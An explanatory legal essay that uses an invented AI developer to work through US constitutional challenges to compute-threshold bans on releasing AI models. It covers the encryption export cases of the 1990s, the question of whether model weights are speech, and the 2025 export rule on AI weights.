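# Legal challenges to general limits on AI model development and release, and exemptions for individual developers

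## General rules, individual exemptions and the two kinds of legal challenge

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that regulate advanced AI models partly by size. These laws use a compute threshold, a number of training operations (usually 10^25 or 10^26) above which a rule applies to a model. Such a rule is general because it covers every model above the threshold, regardless of who built it or how it behaves, so it will eventually apply to a developer who is convinced that its own model is harmless. That developer can ask a court to strike the rule down, either for everyone or only for itself. It can also seek an exemption, meaning any release of one party or model from a general rule. In the United States, constitutional law mostly determines the outcome in court, while the chance of an exemption depends mainly on how legislators and regulators wrote the rule.

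Calder AI, an invented company, has just finished a language model whose training took 1.4 × 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications). Its home state bans the release of any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, which is about 58 days of work for 20,000 chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second. Calder and an outside evaluator have both tested the model, and neither found a dangerous ability. The company can challenge the ban as a whole, challenge it only as it applies to this model, ask for an exemption if the law offers one, or comply and keep the model in-house.

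The ban is invented too, and it is stricter than any compute-based rule now in force in the United States or the EU. Most of those rules regulate disclosure and process. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires frontier developers, the companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, to publish a report on each new model and notify the state of serious safety incidents. The largest must also publish the framework they use to manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act follows a similar pattern. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and its provider must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report incidents and keep the model secure. A developer that meets these requirements may release its model.

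Direct limits on release are rarer and narrower. Governments have required export licences for sending model weights abroad (the learned numbers that, with the architecture, make up a working model), banned single capabilities and, in June 2026, issued an order against the models of one company, Anthropic. The European Commission can also ask a provider to withdraw a particular model from the market. As of early December 2026, no court is known to have ruled on a release ban based on compute alone, so Calder's prospects have to be inferred from cases about bail, party primaries, social media and the paving of a street in Denver.

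### Attacking the rule or its application

A suit against the whole ban is a facial challenge, a claim that a law is invalid as written, in all or too many of its applications. A suit about Calder's model alone is an as-applied challenge, a claim that the law is invalid only in its effect on a particular party or situation. Calder can plead both at once. The Congressional Research Service warns in its briefing for members of Congress, *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), that the distinction is not always clear and mostly concerns how broad a remedy the challenger wants.

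The Supreme Court has deliberately made facial challenges hard to win. The ordinary test comes from a bail case, *United States v. Salerno* (1987). A federal statute let judges hold people before trial if no conditions of release would keep the public safe, and prosecutors used it against Anthony Salerno. An appeals court struck the provision down, but the Supreme Court reversed, holding that a challenger must show that "no set of circumstances exists under which the Act would be valid". The Court did not decide whether Salerno's own detention was unconstitutional on its particular facts, because he had not argued that it was.

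If this test is read literally, Calder's challenge is almost hopeless. The state needs only one example of a model over the limit that it could lawfully keep off the market, and a model that provides working recipes for nerve agents would probably be enough.

In *Washington State Grange v. Washington State Republican Party* (2008), the Supreme Court stated the test a little less strictly. Washington's voters had adopted a primary in which candidates state a party preference on the ballot and the top two advance. The parties sued before the state had held an election under the new system, arguing that voters would mistake these candidates for party nominees. Justice Thomas acknowledged that some justices had criticised the *Salerno* wording, but wrote that they all agreed a facial challenge fails if the law has a "plainly legitimate sweep". The parties lost because they were only guessing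 that voters would be confused, and the state might design a ballot that prevented confusion.

Eight years earlier the same Court had struck down California's blanket primary, and comparing the two cases is more useful to Calder than either formula. In California, the law's own terms let non-members pick a party's nominee, so the defect was there in every election. In Washington the alleged defect depended on facts that nobody yet had. "Compute is a poor guide to danger" looks like the Washington kind of argument, since it may be true of Calder's model and false of the next one, and a court would probably tell Calder to bring it as applied. A statute that let an official license models with no criteria at all would be more like California's, because the flaw would be in the text. (Developers of encryption software made an argument of that type in the 1990s.)

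Free-speech claims face an easier test, but it is still hard to meet. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws limiting how large platforms remove, rank and label posts. Trade associations had won preliminary injunctions, which block enforcement while a court decides the case. Only one of the two injunctions survived on appeal. The justices threw out both appeal rulings because neither court had done the analysis that a facial challenge requires.

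Justice Kagan wrote that a court doing this analysis must first establish which activities, by which actors, the law covers. It then decides which of those applications violate the First Amendment and measures them against the rest. The challenger wins if "a substantial number" of applications are unconstitutional, "judged in relation to the statute's plainly legitimate sweep". The parties in *Moody* had argued almost entirely about Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. Nobody had worked out whether the laws also reached Gmail's filters, customer reviews on Etsy, payments between friends on Venmo, or Uber. Kagan explained why Texas would probably not succeed in enforcing its law against the main feeds, but the platforms still did not win their facial challenge.

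A numerical example shows how much the tests differ. Suppose 20 models exceed the threshold in Calder's state and, generously, that a judge can decide whether the ban is constitutional for each one.

- If the ban is unconstitutional for all 20, Calder's facial challenge succeeds under either test.
- If it is unconstitutional for 17 and valid for 3, Calder wins under the First Amendment test and loses under *Salerno*.
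- If it is unconstitutional for 7 and valid for 13, Calder loses under *Salerno* and very likely under the First Amendment test as well.

The last case is arguable. Kagan wrote that a law falls only if its unconstitutional applications "substantially outweigh" its constitutional ones, and seven does not outweigh thirteen, though it might still count as "a substantial number". Judges don't really count like this, however, and Kagan left open that a law's principal targets might deserve more weight in the comparison than its fringes. Applications can also be divided by something other than the model. Posting weights for anyone to download, selling access through a website and lending the model to one hospital are three different applications of a ban on release, and a court could treat them differently. Calder's as-applied claim is the same in all three cases. If its model is among the 7, or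 the 17, Calder wins its own case whatever happens to the rule.

Facial challenges are common despite these tests. Fallon (2020) argued in *Facial Challenges* that they are the norm among constitutional cases on the Supreme Court's docket, and that the Court had begun to admit this after decades of denial. One way to reconcile this with *Salerno* is that judges often find a defect that is the same for every plaintiff, such as an illegitimate purpose. That defect invalidates every application of the law, so judges don't have to count the invalid ones.

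### How good a reason the state needs

To decide which applications of a law are constitutional, a judge must know how strong a justification to demand. US courts call this the level of scrutiny and use three main levels. Under rational-basis review, the norm for ordinary economic regulation, a law stands if it is rationally related to a legitimate aim, and challengers rarely win. Intermediate scrutiny, in the form that *Moody* describes, requires the law to further a substantial government interest that is "unrelated to the suppression of free expression" without restricting much more speech than that interest requires. Strict scrutiny, the most demanding level, requires the state to show a compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to serve it.

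The level of scrutiny can depend on how heavy the burden is. In the Washington primary case, the Supreme Court explained that election rules that severely burden freedom of association get strict scrutiny, while a state's important regulatory interests will generally justify modest burdens. The burden Washington imposed was modest, so the state's interest in informing voters was enough.

Calder's case depends almost entirely on whether releasing a model counts as speech. If it does not, the ban gets rational-basis review, and the safety of Calder's model is close to irrelevant because legislatures may draw rough lines. A speed limit is constitutional even as applied to an excellent driver, and a state could reasonably think that models above 10^26 operations are more dangerous on average, even if some are not. Whether the threshold fits the risk is a separate dispute, which state legislators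 have debated at length. If release does count as speech, the state must defend how closely the ban fits its purpose. A ban that covers safe models then begins to look too broad, and Calder's test results become legal evidence.

*Moody* does not settle which it is. The Supreme Court held that curating a feed is expressive, but it also noted that a company may be expressing itself in one function and not in another. The justices did not choose between strict and intermediate scrutiny, because Texas's stated aim of correcting the mix of viewpoints on the platforms failed even intermediate scrutiny, the weaker test. A state worried about chemical weapons or attacks on hospitals would have a far stronger aim, so the dispute would be over how closely its law fits that aim.

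### Suing early, and what a win brings

Calder can bring a pre-enforcement challenge, a suit filed before the state has enforced the law against it, so it does not have to release the model and be fined before arguing that the law is unconstitutional. It must have standing, which requires an injury that is concrete, particular to it, and actual or imminent, that the defendant caused, and that a court can remedy. In *First Choice Women’s Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026), the Supreme Court restated that a plaintiff meets the imminence requirement before enforcement if it faces "a credible threat of enforcement".

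In *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*, a state attorney general had subpoenaed a nonprofit for information about its donors. According to Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues' (2026) summary of the unanimous ruling, the subpoena was an injury as soon as it arrived, although no court had enforced it, because it would scare donors away and so burden freedom of association. Calder has a finished model, wants to release it and faces a ban already in force, which ought to be enough of a threat to support a challenge unless the state promises not to enforce the ban. A start-up that hopes to train such a model in three years is in a weaker position. The subpoena ruling is probably less help to a developer that objects to handing over safety documents, unless it can show that the demand itself burdens a protected right.

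If Calder had sued and won a few years ago, a federal judge might have blocked the ban for every developer in the country. The Supreme Court ended most orders of that kind in *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025). Three district judges had blocked President Trump's executive order on birthright citizenship for everyone, not just for the people, organisations and states that had sued. The justices held, six to three, that such universal injunctions likely exceed the power Congress gave federal courts in 1789. A court may give each plaintiff "complete relief" but no more. Justice Barrett gave the example of a pregnant plaintiff, who gets complete relief from an order that protects her own child. Extending the order to other people's children would not help her any further.

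Calder's injunction would therefore protect Calder, and a rival with a similar model would need its own suit. *CASA* concerned a federal order, but its reasoning is about the powers of federal courts, so it should apply equally to a suit against state officials. The rival could cite Calder's ruling, and a decision from an appeals court would bind the trial judges beneath it. The "complete relief" standard is also somewhat flexible. If the ban punished websites that host forbidden models, an order that covered Calder but not its hosting company would do little good, and a judge could reasonably extend it to the host.

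Other routes to broad relief remain. Sohoni (2026), in the *Stanford Law Review*, lists class actions, suits by associations and by states, and universal remedies under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that governs how federal agencies make rules and how courts review them. On the last of these, Just Security's *Pathways to "universal" relief after Trump v. CASA* notes that the *CASA* majority declined, in a footnote, to decide whether courts may still vacate an agency's action (which most judges have understood to mean canceling it for everyone). The Congressional Research Service, in *Trump v. CASA, Inc. and Nationwide Injunctions During the Second Trump Administration*, also thinks it is not yet clear how much *CASA* will change.

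Not all of these options are open to an AI developer. A court can vacate a rule only when a federal agency wrote it, so this remedy is unavailable against a state statute. A class action requires so many members that joining them all as parties is impracticable, and there may well be too few companies training models above 10^26 operations to meet that requirement. A suit by a trade association looks more promising, and that is how the platforms proceeded in *Moody*.

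*CASA* also narrows the practical gap between the two kinds of challenge, because Calder gets an order protecting itself whether it wins facially or as applied. A facial win protects Calder for longer because it also covers next year's model. An as-applied win covers this model on these facts, so next year's model, with ten times the compute and different test results, may need a new case.

### When a developer has a right to a hearing

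So far Calder has been asking judges to overrule the legislature. It could make the more modest demand that someone in government consider its evidence before the ban applies to it. The Constitution probably does not entitle it to that, for reasons set out in two old tax cases from Denver.

In *Londoner v. City and County of Denver* (1908), the city had paved a street and charged the cost to the owners of adjoining land, lot by lot. Several owners objected in writing, as the city allowed, but the city council approved the charges in a special session without telling them. The Supreme Court held that this denied due process. When a legislature leaves it to a lesser body to decide "whether, in what amount, and upon whom" to levy a tax, the taxpayer must have a chance to argue, however briefly, and to offer proof, however informal. The council could decide to pave the street without a hearing,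 but it had to hear the owners before deciding what each of them owed.

Seven years later, state boards raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 per cent, again without a hearing, but this time the owners lost. Justice Holmes, who had dissented in the paving case, wrote for the Supreme Court in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization of Colorado* (1915) that when a rule applies to more than a few people, it is impracticable to give each of them a direct voice. He reasoned that legislatures pass general laws that hurt individuals, "sometimes to the point of ruin", without hearing them first, and that people are protected by their political power over those who make the rules. Holmes distinguished the paving case because it involved few people and the city had affected each of them "upon individual grounds".

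A ban at 10^26 operations is a general rule in Holmes's sense, so Calder has no constitutional right to a hearing on whether its own model is safe. An order that named Calder's model, based on findings about that model, would be much closer to the paving case. Calder could probably insist on a hearing, although its extent, and whether it came before or after the order took effect, would depend on the circumstances. A threshold so high that only three companies exceed it is a harder case. It affects few people, but on a common ground, and Holmes's wording suggests that it is still a general rule. The way legislators draft a limit therefore affects the procedure they owe. Each developer has a good claim to a hearing if an agency must decide case by case which models are dangerous, but not if the law sets a numerical threshold.

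### Five kinds of exemption

A rule may grant a right to individual treatment even where the constitution does not. Exemptions differ mainly in who must act and what happens if no one does.

| Kind of exemption | How a model gets out | If the developer does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from scope | The text leaves the model out | The rule does not apply | The January 2025 US export rule left out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download |
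| Rebuttable presumption | The developer shows that its model is not risky, despite being over the threshold | The presumption stands | The EU AI Act's presumption of systemic risk at 10^25 operations |
| Licence | An official gives permission | The activity stays illegal | US export licences for encryption software in the 1990s |
| Waiver or variance | A regulator sets the rule aside for one applicant, on request | The rule applies in full | Waivers of federal broadcasting rules |
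| Sandbox | A regulator relaxes some rules for a supervised trial | The rule applies in full | Texas's AI sandbox, with trials of up to 36 months |

An exclusion is the easiest of these for a developer, who needs nobody's approval and can plan around the text. If the invented ban counted only the final training run, and Calder had spent a third of its 1.4 × 10^26 operations on earlier experiments, the model would count as about 0.9 × 10^26 and Calder could release it immediately. The state might dispute the arithmetic, but that dispute would be about what the statute means and would raise no constitutional question.

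A rebuttable presumption suits Calder's actual complaint best, because it makes the safety of the individual model the legal question. The developer bears the burden of proof, though, and somebody must decide what counts as proof. With both licences and waivers, a company applies and an official decides. But under a licensing scheme the legislature expects everyone who wants to do the activity to apply, and permission may be routine, whereas under a waiver scheme it expects everyone to comply, and an applicant must explain why it is special. A sandbox is temporary and could let Calder gather evidence under a regulator's supervision, but it would not settle whether the model may go on general release.

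The ban as enacted contains none of the five, so Calder must litigate or comply. The state might have been wiser to include one. In *Salerno* the Supreme Court held that the Act's procedures survived a facial challenge because each detainee received a hearing with counsel, witnesses, cross-examination, written findings and a demanding standard of proof. By the same reasoning, a compute ban with a serious exemption procedure should be harder to strike down as a whole. The procedure would also help developers, because a refusal would rest on grounds specific to one model, and the developer could contest those grounds on the evidence.

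## Encryption software in the 1990s: challenges to a licence for releasing code

An exemption procedure can also lead a US court to strike down a rule as written, however good its purpose, if the rule restricts speech and officials may excuse whomever they like. Three men who wanted to release encryption software made versions of that argument against the federal government in the 1990s. Their cases are probably the closest American precedent for a licence to release AI models. The courts disagreed on nearly every point, and the government relaxed its licensing rule before any of the cases reached the Supreme Court.

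### A licence for publishing code

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. US officials worried that strong encryption software, once abroad, would let foreign governments and terrorists hide their communications. Until the end of 1996 the State Department controlled such software as a munition, on the same list as tanks and body armour. President Clinton then transferred control of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department, which still required a licence to export it.

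The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, described the Commerce Department's version of the rules in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). Anyone exporting encryption software needed a licence first. Posting the software on the internet counted as exporting unless the publisher took steps to keep foreigners out, but code printed on paper needed no licence. Officials decided case by case whether each export was consistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". They had 90 days to decide or to refer the application to the President, who had no deadline. An applicant who was refused could appeal within the department but could not go to court. Other software was exempt if it was already public or available abroad, but encryption software was not.

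The rule also set lighter requirements for mass-market programs with 40-bit keys than for stronger ones, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio noted in *Junger v. Daley* (1998). A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for an intelligence agency to try them all, whereas a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^38. Like the compute used to train a model, key length is easy to measure and stands in for something harder to measure. But key length is a better proxy than compute because it directly determines how long it takes to try every key.

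### Karn's diskette

In 1994 Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of several encryption algorithms. Source code is the form in which programmers write a program. Another program, a compiler, must turn it into binary object code before a computer can run it. The department said he could export the book. A week later he asked about a diskette containing the same code, and the department told him it was a munition.

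Karn sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia and lost in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996). He argued that treating the diskette and the book differently was arbitrary, but Judge Charles Richey refused to consider that argument under the Administrative Procedure Act because Congress had barred courts from reviewing which items were munitions. Contrary to the usual preference for narrow challenges, Richey reasoned that a court need decide only once whether an agency has exceeded its powers, whereas reviewing the status of one item would invite every disappointed exporter to sue. Under a similar statute, a developer who claims only that officials have misclassified its model may be unable to get a court to review that claim.

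Congress could not bar Karn's constitutional claims, so Richey decided those. He assumed that the source code was speech. Because the government was restricting the code to protect intelligence-gathering, and not because it disliked the ideas, he applied intermediate scrutiny. He used the test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a Supreme Court case about burning draft cards, and found that the rule passed.

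Karn had argued that his algorithms were already available abroad, or were so weak that the National Security Agency could break them. Calder would make a very similar argument, that its model does no harm, whatever the rule's purpose. Richey refused to examine Karn's argument because he saw it as a disagreement with the President's foreign policy, which he thought judges should not second-guess. He also rejected a late challenge to a vague provision about "technical data", because the department had not applied it to Karn and because courts rarely entertain facial challenges to content-neutral rules.

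### Attacking the licence itself

Daniel Bernstein had more success by challenging the way officials granted licences. A rule that forbids speech unless an official licenses it first is a prior restraint, and US courts presume that such rules are unconstitutional.

In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), the Supreme Court had explained when a speaker may challenge a licensing law on its face. Lakewood, Ohio, required newspapers to get a permit for newsracks on public property, and its mayor could refuse one by stating that it was not in the public interest. The Court let the newspaper challenge the ordinance without applying for a permit, because an official with that much discretion could punish a hostile newspaper without leaving evidence, and newspapers that knew this might soften their coverage to stay in favour.

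Under *Lakewood*, a challenger must show that the scheme gives officials substantial power to discriminate by content or viewpoint, and that the licensed activity is tied closely enough to expression to make censorship a real threat. An ordinary building permit fails the second requirement. A mayor could use one to punish a newspaper that wants a new printing plant, but he would seldom have the chance, so the newspaper has to wait until he actually does this before suing.

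The Ninth Circuit noted in a footnote that "facial challenge" has two meanings here. The challenger need not apply for a licence first, and may win even if a better-drafted law could have forbidden what he wanted to do. A licence without criteria has the same defect for every applicant, so a court can avoid most of the counting of a law's valid and invalid applications under *Salerno* and *Moody*. The developer of a truly dangerous model could therefore, in principle, win on the same ground as Calder.

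Some licensing schemes survive because their procedures are good enough. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas showed them, and the Supreme Court listed three safeguards:

1. The restraint lasts only for a brief, specified period.
2. A court can review the decision quickly.
3. The censor has to go to court to suppress the speech, and bears the burden of proof there.

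Judges disagree about whether the third applies to every licensing scheme.

### Bernstein's four pages

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. He wanted to publish a paper about it, its source code, and instructions in English for programming a computer to do the same thing. The State Department told him that he needed a licence for all three. Only after he sued did it concede that the paper was exempt. The code filled fewer than four printed pages and couldn't encrypt anything because Bernstein had left out a necessary component.

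Trial judge Marilyn Hall Patel held first the State Department's and then the Commerce Department's licensing rules invalid on their face. In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed, two to one. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that the "national security and foreign policy interests" standard was "little better than no constraint at all". The scheme also failed the first two *Freedman* safeguards, because an application could remain with the President indefinitely and no court could review a refusal.

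The harder issue was whether source code was expressive enough for *Lakewood* to apply. Fletcher relied on evidence that cryptographers write source code for each other to read, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code, unlike a recipe or a blueprint, can control a machine directly. Fletcher answered that source code has to be compiled first, and also that expression doesn't lose its protection just because it is useful. She added that much software is surely not expressive, and gave no opinion on object code.

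The ruling left open two questions that matter for AI. Fletcher didn't choose a level of scrutiny, because the flaws in the licensing procedure were enough to decide the case. The government also hadn't invoked the narrow exception for publications that would directly and imminently endanger national security. Justice Stewart described that standard in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Pentagon Papers case, as "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. A state might plausibly try to meet it for a model that gives out working recipes for nerve agents, but would have little hope of doing so for Calder's model.

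Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He thought that most people who export encryption code are supplying a tool, so the rule was a general one about conduct and nobody could challenge it on its face. He would have sent the case back for the trial judge to consider Bernstein's as-applied claim, which he thought might well succeed. The judges therefore disagreed mainly about whether to strike down the licensing scheme, and were fairly close on whether an academic could publish four pages of code.

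### Junger's website

Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to put encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department told him in 1997 that four of his five programs needed a licence. He sued without applying for one.

Judge Gwin, in the Ohio court, reasoned that source code, unlike a recipe, which instructs a cook, "actually performs the function it describes", so exporting it is conduct that only occasionally communicates anything. Nelson later quoted this view in his *Bernstein* dissent. Gwin rejected the facial challenge, comparing the export rules to a Seattle ban on sitting on pavements, which survived a facial attack although people sometimes sit down in protest. Junger also claimed overbreadth, which allows a plaintiff to rely on the harm a law does to other speakers. Gwin rejected this claim because the other academics Junger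 had in mind suffered the same harm as he did.

Gwin then applied intermediate scrutiny. He counted the rule's lighter treatment of 40-bit software in the government's favour, as evidence that officials had matched the burden to the risk. A state with several compute thresholds and heavier duties at each higher one could make the same argument, which would be more persuasive than a defence of a single cut-off.

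In *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley, United States Secretary of Commerce* (2000), the Sixth Circuit reversed the district court and held that the First Amendment protects source code. The judges reasoned that programmers use source code to communicate, as musicians use scores that most people can't read. A court considers what the code can do at the next stage, when it decides whether the government has a good enough reason to restrict it.

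The Sixth Circuit also said that, although national security can outweigh free speech, the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the rule will actually reduce them. The record did not settle either point. Richey had refused to consider these questions. Calder's test results could therefore be central before a judge who followed the Sixth Circuit, but would count for almost nothing before one who followed Richey.

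### How the government ended the cases

None of these rulings ended its case. Karn's appeal was decided first. In *Karn v. U.S. Department of State* (1997), the D.C. Circuit sent the case back because the Commerce Department had taken over the licences, and it did not decide the constitutional issues. According to a later opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Karn asked for an evidentiary hearing on the availability of the code abroad and the actual effect of its export on national security. Richey had declined to examine these points. He had since died, and a new judge granted an evidentiary hearing in February 1999, according to *The Applied Cryptography Case* (Karn, 1999).

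In January 2000 the Commerce Department amended the rules so that people could in effect freely export publicly available encryption source code. Karn let the court dismiss his case as moot. He later wrote, on another page of *The Applied Cryptography Case*, that "for all practical purposes I got everything I wanted", though he would have preferred to win.

In September 1999 a majority of the Ninth Circuit's judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel, and the court's order in *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice* (1999) withdrew Fletcher's opinion in Bernstein's favour. The opinion therefore binds no court, although lawyers still cite its reasoning. Bernstein writes on his website, cr.yp.to, that the government then added a big exception to its rules before the rehearing could take place.

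Bernstein continued his challenge, arguing that the new rules were still too burdensome. According to Brausch (2016), Patel, who had ruled for him three times, ruled against him in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* in 2003 because he lacked standing. The reporter Declan McCullagh (2003) wrote that the case ended only after the Bush administration said it would no longer try to enforce parts of the rules. Such a promise removes the credible threat of enforcement that a pre-enforcement challenge needs. The Sixth Circuit had meanwhile told the Ohio court to decide whether Junger could challenge the amended rules on their face, and no ruling on that point is known.

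The firmest surviving statement is the Sixth Circuit's, that source code is protected speech, but the court did not decide whether the licence was valid. A government that is losing a case, or fears it might, can change the rule for everyone and leave no judgment for the next plaintiff to cite. The rule change is still a good result for a developer that only wants to release something.

### Later cases about code that does things

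Courts have since tended to accept that code can be speech but still uphold the restriction. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios sued a hacker magazine's publisher for posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The Second Circuit agreed that code is speech, but it applied intermediate scrutiny because the statute targeted what the program did, and it upheld an order against the publisher.

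The dispute over gun files is closer to open-weight AI. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted files for making gun parts with a 3D printer. In 2013 the State Department told it to take them down, under the same arms regulations that had covered Karn's diskette. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused the company a preliminary injunction by two votes to one, without deciding whether it was likely to win on the First Amendment. The majority reasoned that wrongly refusing the injunction would harm the company only temporarily, whereas files released during the lawsuit would stay on the internet permanently. The government settled in 2018, and several states then sued to stop the settlement taking effect.

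That reasoning about irreversible harm would apply at least as strongly to model weights. A developer that wants to post weights for anyone to download would probably have trouble getting a preliminary injunction, even with a good legal argument. A court could more easily grant one to a developer that sells access through a website, because that developer can switch the model off if it later loses the case.

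### Are model weights speech?

The 1990s reasoning is hard to apply to model weights. Fletcher protected source code because people write it for other people to read. Nobody writes weights, and nobody can learn an idea by reading billions of numbers, as a cryptographer can by reading Snuffle. Weights look more like object code, and Fletcher expressly declined to decide whether object code is protected.

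Some lawyers would say that this overlooks what language models are made of. An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argues that because these models represent expressive activity, they are themselves "pure speech" and restrictions on them should face strict scrutiny. It concedes that the point is contestable and that lawmakers could still regulate AI systems. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) instead argues from the output of AI systems, relying partly on the public's right to information. The Center for Democracy & Technology was more cautious in its comments to a Commerce Department agency (CDT, 2024), saying that the government may need to tailor its rules on open models to satisfy the First Amendment.

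Another argument, closer to Bernstein's own, is that researchers publish weights so that others can check their results and study how a model works. Fletcher counted peer review among the reasons for protecting source code. This argument is persuasive for a university that posts a small model to demonstrate a training method, but much less so for a company like Calder that is launching a product.

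Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, argues in Lawfare that developers have no general First Amendment right to distribute weights. He notes that the *Bernstein* court never said when code's function would outweigh its expression. A second Lawfare article defends a hypothetical bill that would restrict the transmission of dangerous models' weights. It argues that the law would regulate weights for what they do, since they generally express nothing, and that courts have repeatedly upheld restrictions based on function, even for source code.

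Peter Salib's article in the *Washington University Law Review* focuses on AI output. He argues that a chatbot's answers are no more its maker's speech than a child's words are the parents', because a chatbot can produce almost any idea, including many that neither its maker nor its user has ever held. He concludes that the answers are not protected speech because they have no protected speaker. He allows some weaker protection, because people use AI systems to speak and to listen, and the First Amendment limits how far a government may regulate tools such as loudspeakers.

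The functional argument is stronger for weights themselves, and it fits how courts have treated code since 2000. But the lack of a general right doesn't rule out particular ones, which is roughly the position Nelson took in *Bernstein*. A developer would probably have a poor chance of overturning a whole rule as a restraint on speech, and a somewhat better chance of protecting an unusual release with an evident scientific or political purpose.

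### Safeguards whatever the answer

Whether model weights are speech matters more for a licence than for a flat ban. If they are, a state that bans models above a compute threshold for safety reasons can argue that its purpose is unrelated to the ideas expressed, and so face only intermediate scrutiny. That argument doesn't defend a discretionary licence. All three judges in *Bernstein*, including Nelson, agreed that the government's purpose is irrelevant to whether a licensing scheme is an unlawful prior restraint.

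Calder's state could accidentally open its ban to this kind of challenge by amending it so that a commissioner may approve a release "in the public interest". *Lakewood* did not apply to the original ban, which gave nobody any discretion. The amended ban would resemble the newsrack ordinance in *Lakewood*, and Calder could challenge it without applying for approval or mentioning the test results. Winning might not help much, however, because courts generally strike out only the invalid part of a statute if the rest can work without it, and here the rest is the original ban. In *Bernstein* the Ninth Circuit upheld the whole declaration against the encryption rules, but only because saving the valid parts would have meant rewriting the rules line by line.

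Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, and argues that lawmakers should build First Amendment protections into any licensing regime for them without waiting for that question to be settled. The encryption cases suggest what such a licence would need. In Calder's state, the statute might require the commissioner to approve a model within 60 days unless tests show that it gives a novice a workable route to a chemical weapon, and let the developer appeal a refusal directly to a judge. That would answer Fletcher's two main objections, and Calder would get a decision about its own model on stated grounds.

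These protections have drawbacks. Automatic approval at the deadline is dangerous if the evaluators have not finished, because the state cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Automatic refusal would leave the developer in Bernstein's position, except that it could go to court. The third *Freedman* safeguard is harder still for the state, which would have to prove in court that a model is dangerous, perhaps with evidence that it doesn't want to make public. Since judges disagree about whether that safeguard always applies, a legislature might reasonably leave it out and accept some risk of losing a facial challenge.

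## The 2025 export rule on model weights: a compute threshold with built-in exceptions

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department extended its export licensing system, which had once covered encryption software, to AI models. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, made the change in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule's 41 pages limited exports of AI chips, but a few created probably the closest thing the United States has had to a general, compute-based limit on releasing models. Four months later, two days before exporters had to comply, the department announced that it was withdrawing the rule. No court is known to have ruled on it.

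### The 10^26 line

The rule added a category, 4E091, to the US export control list for the weights of any AI model trained with 10^26 operations or more. Exporters needed a licence to send these weights to any country, including allies. The rule also covered models trained abroad on chips subject to US export law.

The bureau worried mainly about theft, because a single leak could let someone copy the weights, remove the model's safeguards more easily and keep its abilities permanently. It treated compute as "a reasonable proxy" for performance and promised to consider better measures as they appeared. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because the weights of smaller models were already stored all over the world, so controls on them would have been useless.

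Christopher Kanan, an AI researcher at the University of Rochester, objected that the threshold assumed that scaling up a model automatically makes it dangerous. The bureau's evidence does not really answer this objection, because it showed only that models tend to perform better with more compute, not that every model trained with more than 10^26 operations can help someone build a weapon.

The bureau illustrated how to count training operations with a simple network, a single layer with N weights. Each piece of training data takes 2N operations to process forwards and 4N backwards, when the training program works out how to adjust each weight, so training on D pieces takes 6ND operations. By the same rough arithmetic, a language model with 500 billion weights reaches 10^26 operations after training on about 33 trillion tokens (word fragments).

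Later training, such as fine-tuning, counted towards the total, but collecting and cleaning the data did not. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by one other model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations spent training it as well. Suppose Calder trains a new model with 8 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of them on unpublished text from an older in-house model that took 5 × 10^25 to train. The total is at least 1.3 × 10^26, even before adding the operations spent generating the text, so the new model exceeds the threshold of 10^26.

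### Published weights and a threshold that could rise

Category 4E091 did not apply to weights that their developer had published, meaning made available to the public with no restrictions on sharing them further. The 2025 rule therefore let Calder post its model, trained with 1.4 × 10^26 operations, online for anyone to download. US export regulations have a general exclusion for published information, but in the 1990s it did not cover encryption software.

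The bureau argued that open-weight models were less powerful than the best closed ones (it knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations) and that their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks "for now". Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, gives a more practical reason, that nobody can contain weights once they are public. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this and other exemptions made the control largely symbolic. That is true for developers willing to publish their weights, but much less so for companies whose business depends on keeping them secret, which had the strongest models in early 2025.

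Developers who built on published weights also stayed outside the category if they added no more than 2.5 × 10^25 training operations or 25 per cent of the model's training operations, whichever was higher. (In its explanation in the same document, the bureau gave the first figure as 2 × 10^25.) For example, a start-up that took a published model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and added 2 × 10^25 could export the result without a licence, although the total was 1.1 × 10^26. If it added 4 × 10^25, it would need a licence.

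One unusual provision let the threshold rise. It exempted a closed model trained with fewer operations than the most efficient published methods would need to match the best open-weight model on widely used benchmarks. If matching a new open-weight model would take 2 × 10^26 operations, Calder's closed model, trained with 1.4 × 10^26, would no longer be controlled. The bureau added that the raised threshold should not fall as training methods improved. Otherwise, a more efficient method could bring Calder's model back under control.

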